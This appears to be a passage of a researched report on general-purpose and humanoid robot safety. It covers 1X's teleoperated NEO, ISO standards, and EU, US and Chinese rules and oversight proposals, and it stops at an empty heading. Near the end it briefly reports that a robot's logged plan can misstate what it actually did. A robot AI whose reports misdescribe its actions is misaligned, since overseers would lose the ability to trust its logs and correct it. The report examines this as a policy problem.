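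Reports differ on how much 1X's robot NEO can do alone. 1X's product page describes it as autonomous by default, with a remote employee, called an Expert, available for chores it hasn't learned. But the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, conceded that operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Computerra, a Russian technology magazine, still described NEO as operator-controlled in October 2026.

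The Expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye level, and moves the robot's arms and body. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the Expert can hear what the robot hears. Børnich said in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that NEO can't handle hot, sharp or very heavy things. 1X has blocked cooking for now, so NEO can't make the noodles. The restriction is sensible because it prevents burns and knife wounds without relying on anyone's attention.

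Owners schedule each session and let the Expert in by voice or through an app. Rings of light on NEO's head change colour while a person is in control. Owners can also mark rooms as off limits, have the software blur people in the picture, and refuse to let 1X use their data to improve the robot.

These measures have limits. As SMARTmania points out, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and if the owner puts the bathroom off limits, NEO can't clean it even when no operator is controlling it. Børnich says the robot works better the more data its owner gives up, and he admits that a security breach is always possible. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user's worry that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home while its owner was out. That is speculation, but the robot's cameras and hands would make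 such a search physically possible.

People have already misused pictures from home robots. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum photographed testers' homes to train its software. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in closed social-media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but sharing the pictures broke the companies' contracts.

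Safety and privacy can also conflict. An Expert who helped with the noodles would need to know about the child's allergy, which is medical information. Blurring might also keep the Expert from seeing that someone is in pain.

Full remote control doesn't scale well. NEO's factory can initially build 10,000 robots a year. If each of those robots needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 Experts working eight-hour shifts every day. The company expects the need to shrink because each session provides training data. But Børnich thinks remote control will never disappear, partly because it would let people fix faults in remote places, according to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*. A Swiss company plans a similar handover in factories. According to Embodied AI (2026), the company's robot, AIR, starts every job under an operator's control and typically learns the job within a month, after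 which the operator stays available for anything unfamiliar.

### What a delay does

An Expert sees the room as it was a moment ago, and the robot receives each command a moment after the Expert gives it. Olsen and Goodrich compare this delay to neglect, because the robot is briefly on its own. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, so if the video and command delays total 0.3 seconds, it covers 42 centimetres before any correction reaches it, plus whatever distance it covers while the Expert reacts. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, enough to knock over a glass.

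Distance adds to the delay. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, while its Experts work in the US. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between California and Prague takes at least a tenth of a second. The cameras, video compression and home Wi-Fi add further delay.

In an early test by a journalist, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling all of these movements remotely, and the controls, the robot's hands or the operator's inexperience may explain the results more than delay in the connection does. Researchers could measure the effect of delay by having the same operators repeat the chores with different amounts of added delay and recording the time taken, spills and collisions.

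The operator can reduce the effect of delay by giving the robot a destination, such as a spot on the counter, and letting its software control the movement. The robot can then react immediately to a child's hand, but it needs the skills that the operator was there to provide. It also needs some of those skills if the connection fails, because it would have to put down whatever it was holding and keep its balance without help.

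## How far do robot safety standards reach?

An employer who buys a humanoid robot can't easily tell whether it will stop without falling, or what it will do if a remote operator loses the connection. Buyers and manufacturers rely on safety standards for questions like these. A standard is a published document that lists the significant hazards of one kind of machine, sets requirements for dealing with each, and describes how to check that the requirements are met.

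The main international standards for robots come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety agencies can all help draft them. ISO's robotics committee first circulates a committee draft among its members. Once they agree, the national bodies vote on the next version, which at least 75 percent of those voting must approve. A last vote confirms the final draft (ISO, 2026).

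Standards are voluntary, but they can become binding in practice. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard for industrial robots, is also a European standard. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume a robot built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, said companies have no choice but to comply once a customer or regulator demands certification.

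This pressure works only where somebody requires certification. Oitzman (2025) predicted in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that companies would not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027, because humanoids couldn't safely work beside people until new standards were finished. Agility's use of barriers is consistent with that prediction, but Chinese manufacturers and show operators have not waited for the new standards.

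### One humanoid in two workplaces

Suppose a two-legged robot spends its mornings in a factory, moving boxes from a conveyor to a shelf, and its afternoons in a care home, serving drinks. Different standards apply in each place, even though the robot's body and software stay the same.

The relevant standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the application, which, according to ISO (2025), includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. The workpieces matter because they affect the risk. In ISO's example, a small hot bolt can be more harmful to handle than a large box of paper tissues. The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", because a team can validate only an application, not a robot alone, as safe for collaboration. ISO also acknowledges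 that there are too many kinds of application to list every significant hazard in advance.

ISO 10218 therefore assumes that somebody knows the task and that the workplace is closed to the public and staffed by adults. Moving boxes of bolts meets both conditions.

Even there, the standards don't fully cover the robot's legs. Part 1 leaves out hazards from mobility when an arm is part of a mobile platform, and the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. Prather and Keller found only one standard, the American R15.08-1, that doesn't exclude legged robots. Its stability requirements cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the robot's base, not tripping.

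ISO 10218 no longer applies when the robot moves to the care home, where there are visitors and the residents are not working adults. The relevant standard there is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots for both personal and professional use. ISO had a final draft by June 2026.

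The revision comes closer to dealing with general-purpose robots. It has a section on autonomous decisions and actions, and it applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope. But the manufacturer still has to assess particular applications. A company that declares "help around the care home" as the intended use could never finish listing the hazards. If it declares only "serves drinks", the list is short, but staff will predictably ask a robot with two hands to do other things, and the company would have to consider those requests as foreseeable misuse.

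| What the robot does | Main ISO standard | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Moves boxes of bolts in the factory | ISO 10218 | Falls and other hazards of walking |
| Pours an acid in the factory | ISO 10218, in part | The hazards of the acid |
| Serves drinks in the care home | ISO 13482 | In the 2014 edition, active balance |
| Carries a resident to a chair | Neither | The carrying itself |
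| Does an unlisted chore at a resident's request | ISO 13482 | An assessment of that chore |

ISO 10218-1 excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids and bases. Bleach and ammonia are both bases, so the robot's assessors would need other guidance on the danger of mixing them, the most familiar example of a contextual hazard. ISO 10218 also excludes lifting or transporting people, and the draft of ISO 13482 has no requirements for transporting them, so neither standard covers carrying a resident.

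### The coming standard for robots that can fall

ISO is writing a standard to deal with robot falls in factories. According to the proposal for it, which the British trade body MTA circulated in 2025, self-balancing robots were already working in industrial sites although no ISO standard covered their balance. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026 they had a committee draft. Franklin said the target for publication was about May 2028 and called three years a fast schedule. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026.

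ISO's draft standard ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that actively balance, with any number of legs, wheels and arms, including humanoids, four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover homes, museums or care homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang would be outside its scope because it was in a museum, and perhaps also because it was remotely controlled. Like ISO 10218-1, the draft doesn't cover loads such as acids and bases.

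The drafters have to decide what to require of a machine that nobody can make perfectly stable. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account by a robot-parts supplier in the working group, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Some familiar requirements will need to be reconsidered. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards require that stopping a machine create no new hazards, but a walking robot may have to take another step or swing its arms to stop.

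The usual measure of reliability is also hard to apply to humanoids. ISO 10218 typically requires a robot's most critical safety functions to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rate is difficult to establish for balance software, because a humanoid can fall when nothing is broken. Prather and Keller recommend learning from ISO 21448, a car standard for systems that cause danger without a malfunction. The same approach would be useful for general-purpose robots of any shape, since a robot can mix bleach with ammonia while every part works as designed.

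The scope of ISO 25785-1 depends on whether a robot actively balances, regardless of how many tasks it does. The standard will cover a two-legged robot that carries the same crate all day. A separate ISO draft covers industrial mobile robots without active balance, so a robot on a stable wheeled base will fall outside ISO 25785-1 even if it does 50 different jobs in the same factory.

Balance is still a sensible basis for a standard, because it is easier to establish whether a robot needs power to stay upright than to agree on what a humanoid is, which Franklin said the industry has trouble doing. The new standard will help with a risk that comes from the robot's body. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications, which could address changes of task. If that part follows the model of ISO 10218-2, somebody will have to assess each application separately.

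From 2028 the robot in the example would have to meet detailed balance requirements in the morning, among trained adults in the factory, but not in the afternoon, among residents with brittle bones, though it would fall just as hard there. ISO 13482 addresses stability, but according to Prather and Keller, the 2014 edition refers to wheelchair standards for this and doesn't deal with robots that balance themselves. The revised draft has separate provisions on instability while travelling, while carrying loads and in a collision. Another early draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could narrow the gap between the requirements for the two workplaces.

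### Why the IEEE group did not define "humanoid"

Prather and Keller's study comes from a group at IEEE, an international engineering organisation. More than 60 people from industry, universities and regulators met for over a year and published their findings in September 2025. They wanted to identify what standards for humanoids should cover, but they declined to define "humanoid". Requiring a particular feature, such as two legs or a head, would exclude robots that people plainly regard as humanoids, and accepting any human-like feature would make the category too wide to be useful.

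The group recommends classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, behaviour and use. It offers example scales for a later committee to improve. The table applies four of these scales to the robot with two workplaces, assuming it works beside trained staff in the factory and curls up when someone presses its emergency stop.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Factory | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
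| Mobility | 0, fixed in place | 4, can grip handrails or climb | 3 | 3 |
| Arms | 0, none | 4, several arms that can reach the same space | 4 | 4 |
| Who is nearby | 0, fully separated | 4, vulnerable people such as children and patients | 2 | 4 |
| Response to a fault or emergency stop | 0, cuts the power | 4, always placed so that a collapse would harm nobody | 2 | 2 |

These scales describe the robot better than the word "humanoid" does. They show that moving the robot to the care home changes only the people around it, and that its response to a fault should be reassessed for that setting, even if it is good enough for the factory.

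The group also lists nine uses, with the main risks of each and the standards that need extending. For warehouses, it is most concerned about collisions in crowded aisles and load handling, and would extend ISO 10218. For the care of elderly and disabled people, its concerns include physical safety at close quarters and emotional dependence, and it would build on ISO 13482. It considers the combination of risks most severe in outdoor delivery. For general-purpose home assistants, it rates the risks as moderate and puts privacy, cybersecurity and overreliance first.

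That rating for home assistants looks too low. The group treats "general purpose" as one use among nine, but the same household robot might help an elderly person out of a chair, watch a toddler and fix a shelf. Those jobs belong to three other entries on the list, two of which the group considers especially sensitive. A general-purpose robot's rating should at least reflect the risks of every use its owner can give it.

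To avoid conflicting rules, the group suggests dividing the work among three organisations. ASTM International, which specialises in test methods, would write the tests, IEEE would define measures of performance, and ISO would set the safety limits. For a robot carrying a heavy box, for example, ASTM could specify the box and the walking course, IEEE could define how to measure the robot's margin before it tips over, and ISO could decide how large that margin must be when people are nearby. The group outlines six such balance tests, including pushes, uneven ground and handing objects to a person. It acknowledges that covering untested combinations of task, robot and surroundings would take a range of tests so wide that it would be barely practical.

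### Could capability levels keep up with software updates?

ISO took nearly eight years to revise the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. In 2026, Google DeepMind released two versions of its robot model within about four months. A standard that sets outcomes doesn't need rewriting for every new model, but a robot's classification may need to change when its model does. China faces the same problem because its draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 calls for grading robots by capability, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports.

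Some of the IEEE group's levels would still apply after a software update because they describe hardware, such as the number of arms. The group classifies these features separately from behaviours, which new software can change completely. One of its behaviour scales covers how a robot plans its steps, from following preset footsteps to also using its hands for support. If an update moved the care-home robot up this scale, the new level could trigger another round of balance tests.

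But suppose an update teaches the robot to hand out pills. The robot can now poison someone by giving them the wrong medicine, but none of the four levels in the table changes, because it has the same arms and legs, works near the same residents and responds to faults as before. None of the group's scales measures how many tasks a robot can do or how dangerous they are. The closest is a class for robots built to replicate "human capability for general action", but that class describes why the maker chose a human shape, so the update wouldn't change it either.

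Another weakness of the scale for faults is that the group would classify a robot by the best response it is capable of, even if it sometimes does worse. A robot that usually folds up safely but occasionally drops would get the higher level. People standing next to it need to know the worst response to expect, and an update could make that response worse without changing the robot's level.

Capability levels would work better if each applied to a particular software version and came with a list of permitted tasks. An update that added a task would then require a new risk assessment, even if every level stayed the same. The software would also have to enforce the list. Otherwise, a nurse could ask the robot to hand out pills before any update had trained it to do so.

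## What do the EU, the United States and China require?

EU law comes closest to requiring a list of permitted tasks. From January 2027, new machinery rules will require manufacturers who sell robots for work in the EU to declare what the robots are for, and some learning robots will have to stay within the declared uses. The United States has no comparable rule for robots in general. China has a registry of humanoids and plans for many standards, but has so far published few binding rules about what a humanoid may do.

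The table shows how this affects the robot that moves boxes in a factory and serves drinks in a care home.

| Question | EU, from January 2027 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker declare the tasks? | Yes, but the law sets no limit on how broad they are | No general requirement | Not under the humanoid measures described below |
| Must an outside body assess the robot? | Mainly its learned safety functions | Not its behaviour, except in special cases | Not under those measures |
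| What human oversight is compulsory? | Remote supervision where relevant, if the robot moves by itself | None specific to robots | None under those measures |

### Declaring the tasks in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires a risk assessment that covers intended use and foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must also describe the intended use in the instructions and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would be risky, so a warning in the manual may not be enough.

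A new rule applies to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer defines the care-home robot's task as serving drinks, its software must keep it from handing out pills, even if a nurse asks it to.

But the regulation doesn't limit how broadly a company can define a task. A company might define it as "household chores", which would cover almost anything a home robot did. The company would then have to assess the hazards of every chore the definition covers, but it usually does that assessment itself and may do it superficially.

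The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which robots count. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen clearly does, but one running a vision-language-action model that the developer trained in a data centre and leaves unchanged after delivery may not, although its behaviour is just as hard to predict from its code. If such robots don't count, the rule about defined tasks won't cover many of the robots for which it would be most useful.

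Manufacturers have complained about this uncertainty. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European industry associations asked for at least two more years before outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions became compulsory. Trade unions objected that such machines are considered high-risk for good reason. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without explaining why.

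In April, a group was still writing a guide to the regulation, including a part on AI, according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission confirmed that the guide will not be binding.

### Who has to check the robot?

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines under the Machinery Regulation. Only certain categories of machine must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the purpose. Neither "robot" nor "humanoid" is one of those categories.

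Two of the categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that a company sells separately, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. Both apply only if the learned system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. For machines with built-in systems, the outside assessment covers "only those systems".

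Suppose the care-home robot has a self-evolving camera system that stops it when somebody comes too close. A notified body has to assess that system, but not the model that decides what to pour into which glass. If the manufacturer replaces the camera system with a conventional scanner, the compulsory assessment of learned software may disappear altogether, though the robot is just as likely to pour the wrong thing. (A conventional scanner needs its own outside assessment only if the manufacturer doesn't fully apply suitable European standards.)

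This rule makes more sense for a welding arm, which follows a tested program, than for a general-purpose robot, whose choice of action can be as dangerous as a failure to stop. Kim and colleagues' decision gate, which checks a robot's plans, might well count as a safety function. If it does, a company that added a self-evolving gate would face an outside assessment that it could avoid by leaving the gate out.

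The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a sample design, verify each unit, or approve and monitor the company's quality system, so an outside assessment doesn't always involve hands-on testing.

The European Commission can add categories that need outside assessment, and general-purpose robots could qualify. A category qualifies if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. General-purpose robots fit both of these further conditions well.

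Serious risk would be difficult to show. The European Commission has hired a contractor to analyse machinery accidents, but the data mostly cover accidents at work. The contractor tried to use a database that also includes injuries elsewhere, but its structure was incompatible. If a robot scalds a child at home, the accident may therefore never appear in the analysis that helps to decide which machines need outside assessment.

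### What a supervisor must be able to do

The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions without constant human involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it from a distance. The machine must be unable to operate while that function is off.

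The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The supervisor may command the machine only to start, stop, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These commands work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are functioning. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions while carrying out a remote command, so a supervisor can't order it to drive into a person.

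These rules suit a driverless truck in a warehouse, where most dangers come from the truck's movement. They help less when a robot stirs noodles with a contaminated spoon, because nothing would trigger an alert. The regulation also does not limit how many robots one person may supervise.

1X's remote Experts would not fit the definition of a supervisor while they do chores, because they control the robot's arms directly. Remote-controlled machines face stricter rules about stopping. They must stop automatically and immediately if the operator loses control or a regular confirmation signal fails to arrive. For a robot holding a pot of soup, stopping immediately could conflict with another requirement, that nothing the machine is holding may fall.

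Two-legged robots also fit the stopping rules poorly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors. A humanoid could probably use the exception for "operational" stops, which lets the motors stay on as long as the controller monitors the standstill. The regulation has separate stopping rules for travelling that apply instead of these general ones, so a robot that stops while walking may have to meet different requirements from one that stops work while standing at a counter.

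Two other provisions would help human supervisors. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A plain vision-language-action model would need an extra component to put its plan into words.

### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's other main law here is the AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because of what people use it for.

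Human oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
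- interpret its output correctly
- override it or decide not to use it
- stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 of the AI Act is broader than the supervision rules for mobile machines because it covers a person's understanding of the system, explicitly including the tendency to trust it too much, as well as the controls. But it doesn't require anyone to watch the system all the time. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal use, so the Act wouldn't oblige a parent who uses a robot at home to supervise it.

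Article 14 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to most AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements don't apply, because lawmakers were concerned that manufacturers would have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

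Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, risk management, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article from the German occupational safety body KAN, this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

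| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its own supervision rules |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other listed products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

For up to 18 months, a robot in an EU factory will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's supervision rules but nothing equivalent to Article 14. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that how well they work in practice will depend on what the Commission writes.

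The EU's rules may not cover the model that chooses a robot's actions. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treated a product's AI as high-risk only if the product also needed an outside assessment. A robot without a learned safety function could therefore avoid both the assessment and the oversight rules. The Omnibus defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people, which could easily include a model controlling a robot that pours boiling water. But the model would be high-risk only if the robot also met the condition about outside assessment.

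The machinery exemption doesn't cover high-risk uses. If the care-home robot starts recognising residents' emotions, Article 14 could apply directly to that function from December 2027, whether or not anyone classifies it as a safety component. A robot with many abilities is more likely to acquire a regulated use in this way.

### The household exception

The strictest EU rules may not apply to general-purpose robots in the home, where their tasks vary most. The Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance, since the regulation doesn't define the term. A robot vacuum certainly looks like one, and a company could argue that its humanoid just does more of the same work.

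If that argument succeeds, the rules on defined tasks, remote supervision and learned safety functions would not apply. The robot would still have to meet electrical and radio safety requirements and general consumer-safety law. The AI Act could also apply directly, but only if the robot's AI counts as high-risk, because radio equipment is still on the main part of the Act's product list.

A company that sells the same model to care homes would find the exception harder to use, because it covers only appliances intended for domestic use.

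### The United States: duties on employers and lawsuits after harm

No US federal law requires manufacturers of general-purpose robots to declare the robots' tasks or get general approval before selling them. Employers have duties towards their workers, injured people can sue, and employers and courts can use voluntary standards as a guide to good practice.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm their employees. This "general duty" is important because OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, let alone humanoids. Its technical manual, which includes the seven-step risk assessment for robot applications, is non-binding guidance. OSHA does have binding rules for machines in general, such as those on guarding moving parts and shutting off energy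 during repairs.

To enforce the general duty, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published voluntary standard helps with both, because it is evidence that the industry knows about a danger and how to control it. OSHA can easily make the case when a person walks into the path of an arm, but it is harder when a robot causes harm during a task nobody had given it before, since the employer can argue that nobody recognised the hazard.

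The general duty also protects only employees. If the care-home robot spills hot tea on a nurse, OSHA could act against the home, but if it spills the tea on a resident, the resident would have to rely on other laws. None of OSHA's rules apply to families who hire a cleaner or nanny for ordinary housework.

OSHA generally requires a recognised laboratory to have approved workplace electrical equipment, but this approval covers the risk of shock and fire, not the robot's choice of actions. A robot marketed for diagnosing or treating patients may need review by the Food and Drug Administration before sale. Because that requirement depends on the use the maker claims, the maker has a reason to advertise "help around the house" and not mention medicines.

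The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most household products but generally doesn't approve them before sale. A company must notify the commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then seek a recall. Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger need laboratory testing against the relevant safety rules. A household robot that can watch a toddler probably doesn't need this testing, because it isn't designed mainly for children.

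Product liability, which is mostly state law, gives companies a financial reason to be careful. An injured person can argue that the robot's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. In many states, manufacturers have to consider unintended uses they could reasonably foresee. A company that advertises a general-purpose robot as able to do anything will have trouble convincing a court that it couldn't have foreseen an owner asking the robot to carry boiling water.

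However, liability takes effect only after someone is hurt. The injured person also has to prove that a defect caused the injury, which is difficult if a learned model produced an output that even its developers can't explain. A US court can at least order the company to hand over the robot's log, which the family of the girl in Xiangyang requested but did not get.

None of these laws requires a person to supervise a robot, but an employer might have to provide supervision if that is the feasible way to control a known hazard.

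### China: what is binding and what is proposed

China has moved quickly on humanoid robots, but its announcements differ greatly in legal force. Under Chinese law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, while recommended ones are generally voluntary.

In February 2026, a technical committee of China's industry ministry published a national standards system for humanoids and embodied AI, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped to develop it. The system is best understood as a framework that groups standards into six parts: common basics, computing and the robot's "brain", limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Publishing it doesn't by itself make every standard in it compulsory.

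The system covers training and deploying a robot's models, and operating and maintaining the robot in different settings. It is broad enough to address changes of task, but whether it does will depend on the individual standards.

China also gives humanoids lifetime identity codes, which are meant to be unalterable. By May 2026, a ministry-backed platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies, Global Times reported. Chinese factories made roughly 53,000 humanoids between January 2025 and June 2026. Although the production count runs slightly later, the gap suggests that many robots probably had no code yet.

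The committee says every humanoid "must" have a code in future, but the report names no law that requires this. Such a registry would help investigators identify a robot and its maker after an accident. But the code wouldn't show what the robot was supposed to be doing, or whether anyone had assessed that task.

The newest measure is at the earliest stage. In December 2026 the ministry said it would seek public comment on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, according to Global Times. The standard would be binding once adopted, but for now it is only a plan to write one. Under the proposal:

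- robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on
- users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance
- users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch
- robots could not encourage emotional dependence
- companies would need consent to collect data and would have to erase all of it when a robot is scrapped

The confirmation rule makes human approval compulsory for one narrow kind of action. It could apply to a robot that washes or dresses people, depending on how the drafters define intimate contact. The reported proposal has no similar rule for pouring boiling water or handling medicine, and doesn't mention a list of permitted tasks or outside testing. It would also set out the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, which might have helped in Xiangyang, where the museum blamed a staff member.

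From 29 December 2026, China's binding export controls require exporters to have a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad, along with specified joints, software and technologies. The rules are meant to control equipment with military uses, and they don't make the robots safer for people nearby.

General product law also applies. Under China's Civil Code, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product and must warn users or recall the product if it discovers a defect after sale.

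### When an update teaches a home robot to cook

Suppose a company sells a home robot with cooking blocked, as 1X does, and later sends out an update that lets it fry food, so that it may carry hot oil near a toddler. In the EU, the United States and China, the robot could probably start frying without any check by an outside body.

If the EU's Machinery Regulation covers the robot, anyone who professionally makes a "substantial modification" to it takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must assess the robot again. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so the company's own planned cooking update falls outside the definition.

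The company is still responsible, however. Its original risk assessment has to cover the robot's foreseeable lifetime, including how the company expects any self-evolving behaviour to develop. If it planned from the start to add cooking, it should have assessed the risks of hot oil before it sold the first robot. If the robot is self-evolving and its defined task excluded cooking, the company would also have to change that definition. If the update retrained a safety function that a notified body had approved, the company would normally have to return to that body. An update that changed only what the robot cooks would not require this.

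An outside developer might sell the cooking skill instead. This could be a substantial modification because the robot's manufacturer didn't plan it. To qualify, the skill must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires either a protective device that changes the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Frying might meet that test if the robot needed a new sensor to keep children away from the stove. A skill for sorting pills probably wouldn't, even though it could poison someone, because a guard or a sturdier base wouldn't prevent that. The definition focuses on physical hazards and covers contextual ones poorly.

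Owners who modify their own robots for their own use don't become manufacturers at all.

If the robot is a household appliance, EU consumer law may treat the outside developer's pill skill more strictly than machinery law does. The General Product Safety Regulation defines substantial modification more broadly, including digital changes that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that create a new hazard. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules also make manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Consumer law could therefore address a dangerous new skill that machinery law misses, but mostly after the skill has reached people's homes.

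The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the machines it covers to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to their software. Logs of safety-software versions must cover five years, and records of a self-evolving machine's safety decisions must be kept for one year. If a robot burned someone, investigators could find out which version of the safety software was running.

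In the United States, the company could release the update without seeking approval. If the robot then burned people, the company might have to report the defect, fix it with another update, and pay damages. An employer whose robot gained the same skill would have to deal with any recognised hazards to its staff, but workplace law would not impose this duty on a family.

In China, the robot would keep the same identity code after the update. Unless the registry also records software versions and permitted tasks, the robot's entry would be the same whether it could only fold towels or could also fry food. The proposed ethics standard, as reported, contains no rule for this case. If the robot were in another country, the new export controls might matter more because they cover some software, but a licence officer would be checking for military uses, not the dangers of cooking with hot oil.

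## Which oversight regimes have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Suppose a resident asks the care-home robot, which has so far only served drinks, to help her out of bed. Nobody has assessed that task for this robot. She may fall if the robot helps her badly, or if it refuses and she gets up alone. Public bodies, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to handle such requests. In some, a designer or regulator decides years earlier, and in others a carer decides at the bedside.

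### Closer oversight for riskier tasks

GAO's April 2026 survey sets out options for lawmakers, including a risk framework that ties the amount of human oversight to the danger of the situation. The framework would specify which situations need a person, how fast that person must respond, and how often the robot must report. For example, serving drinks might need only a weekly report, while lifting a resident might need a carer ready to take over at once. Lawmakers would also have to plan for places where the robot has no network connection.

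For some uses, GAO suggests a software layer that makes the robot wait for a person to confirm each step of its plan, even if it could do the whole job alone. Its example is a pipeline repair, where the robot can usually pause between steps. A robot helping someone out of bed would have fewer chances to pause. It could wait once the resident is sitting on the edge of the bed, but not when she is halfway to her feet. The carer would have to approve the move from sitting to standing as a single step, even though it is probably the most dangerous part.

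GAO also proposes a "robot observability framework", software that collects logs and live data from every component to show what a robot did and why. GAO argues that nobody can test a robot everywhere it might work, so people need to notice trouble as it develops and shut the robot down quickly. Industry, standards bodies and government agencies would develop the framework together, and lawmakers could later make parts of it compulsory.

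However, Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's plan and its movements don't always match, so a log may give the wrong reason for what the robot did. The log might read "support the resident under both arms" while the motor data show the robot pulling on one wrist. Software could detect the mismatch, but perhaps only after the robot has pulled.

A quick shutdown can also cause harm. GAO warns that a robot holding something heavy could kill a person nearby if its hardware or software failed, so it should never rely on power to hold a large object. Researchers told GAO that current work focuses more on performance than on this need. GAO also expects lawmakers to have trouble agreeing on oversight rules because people's knowledge of the technology varies so much.

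### Robots that can do less

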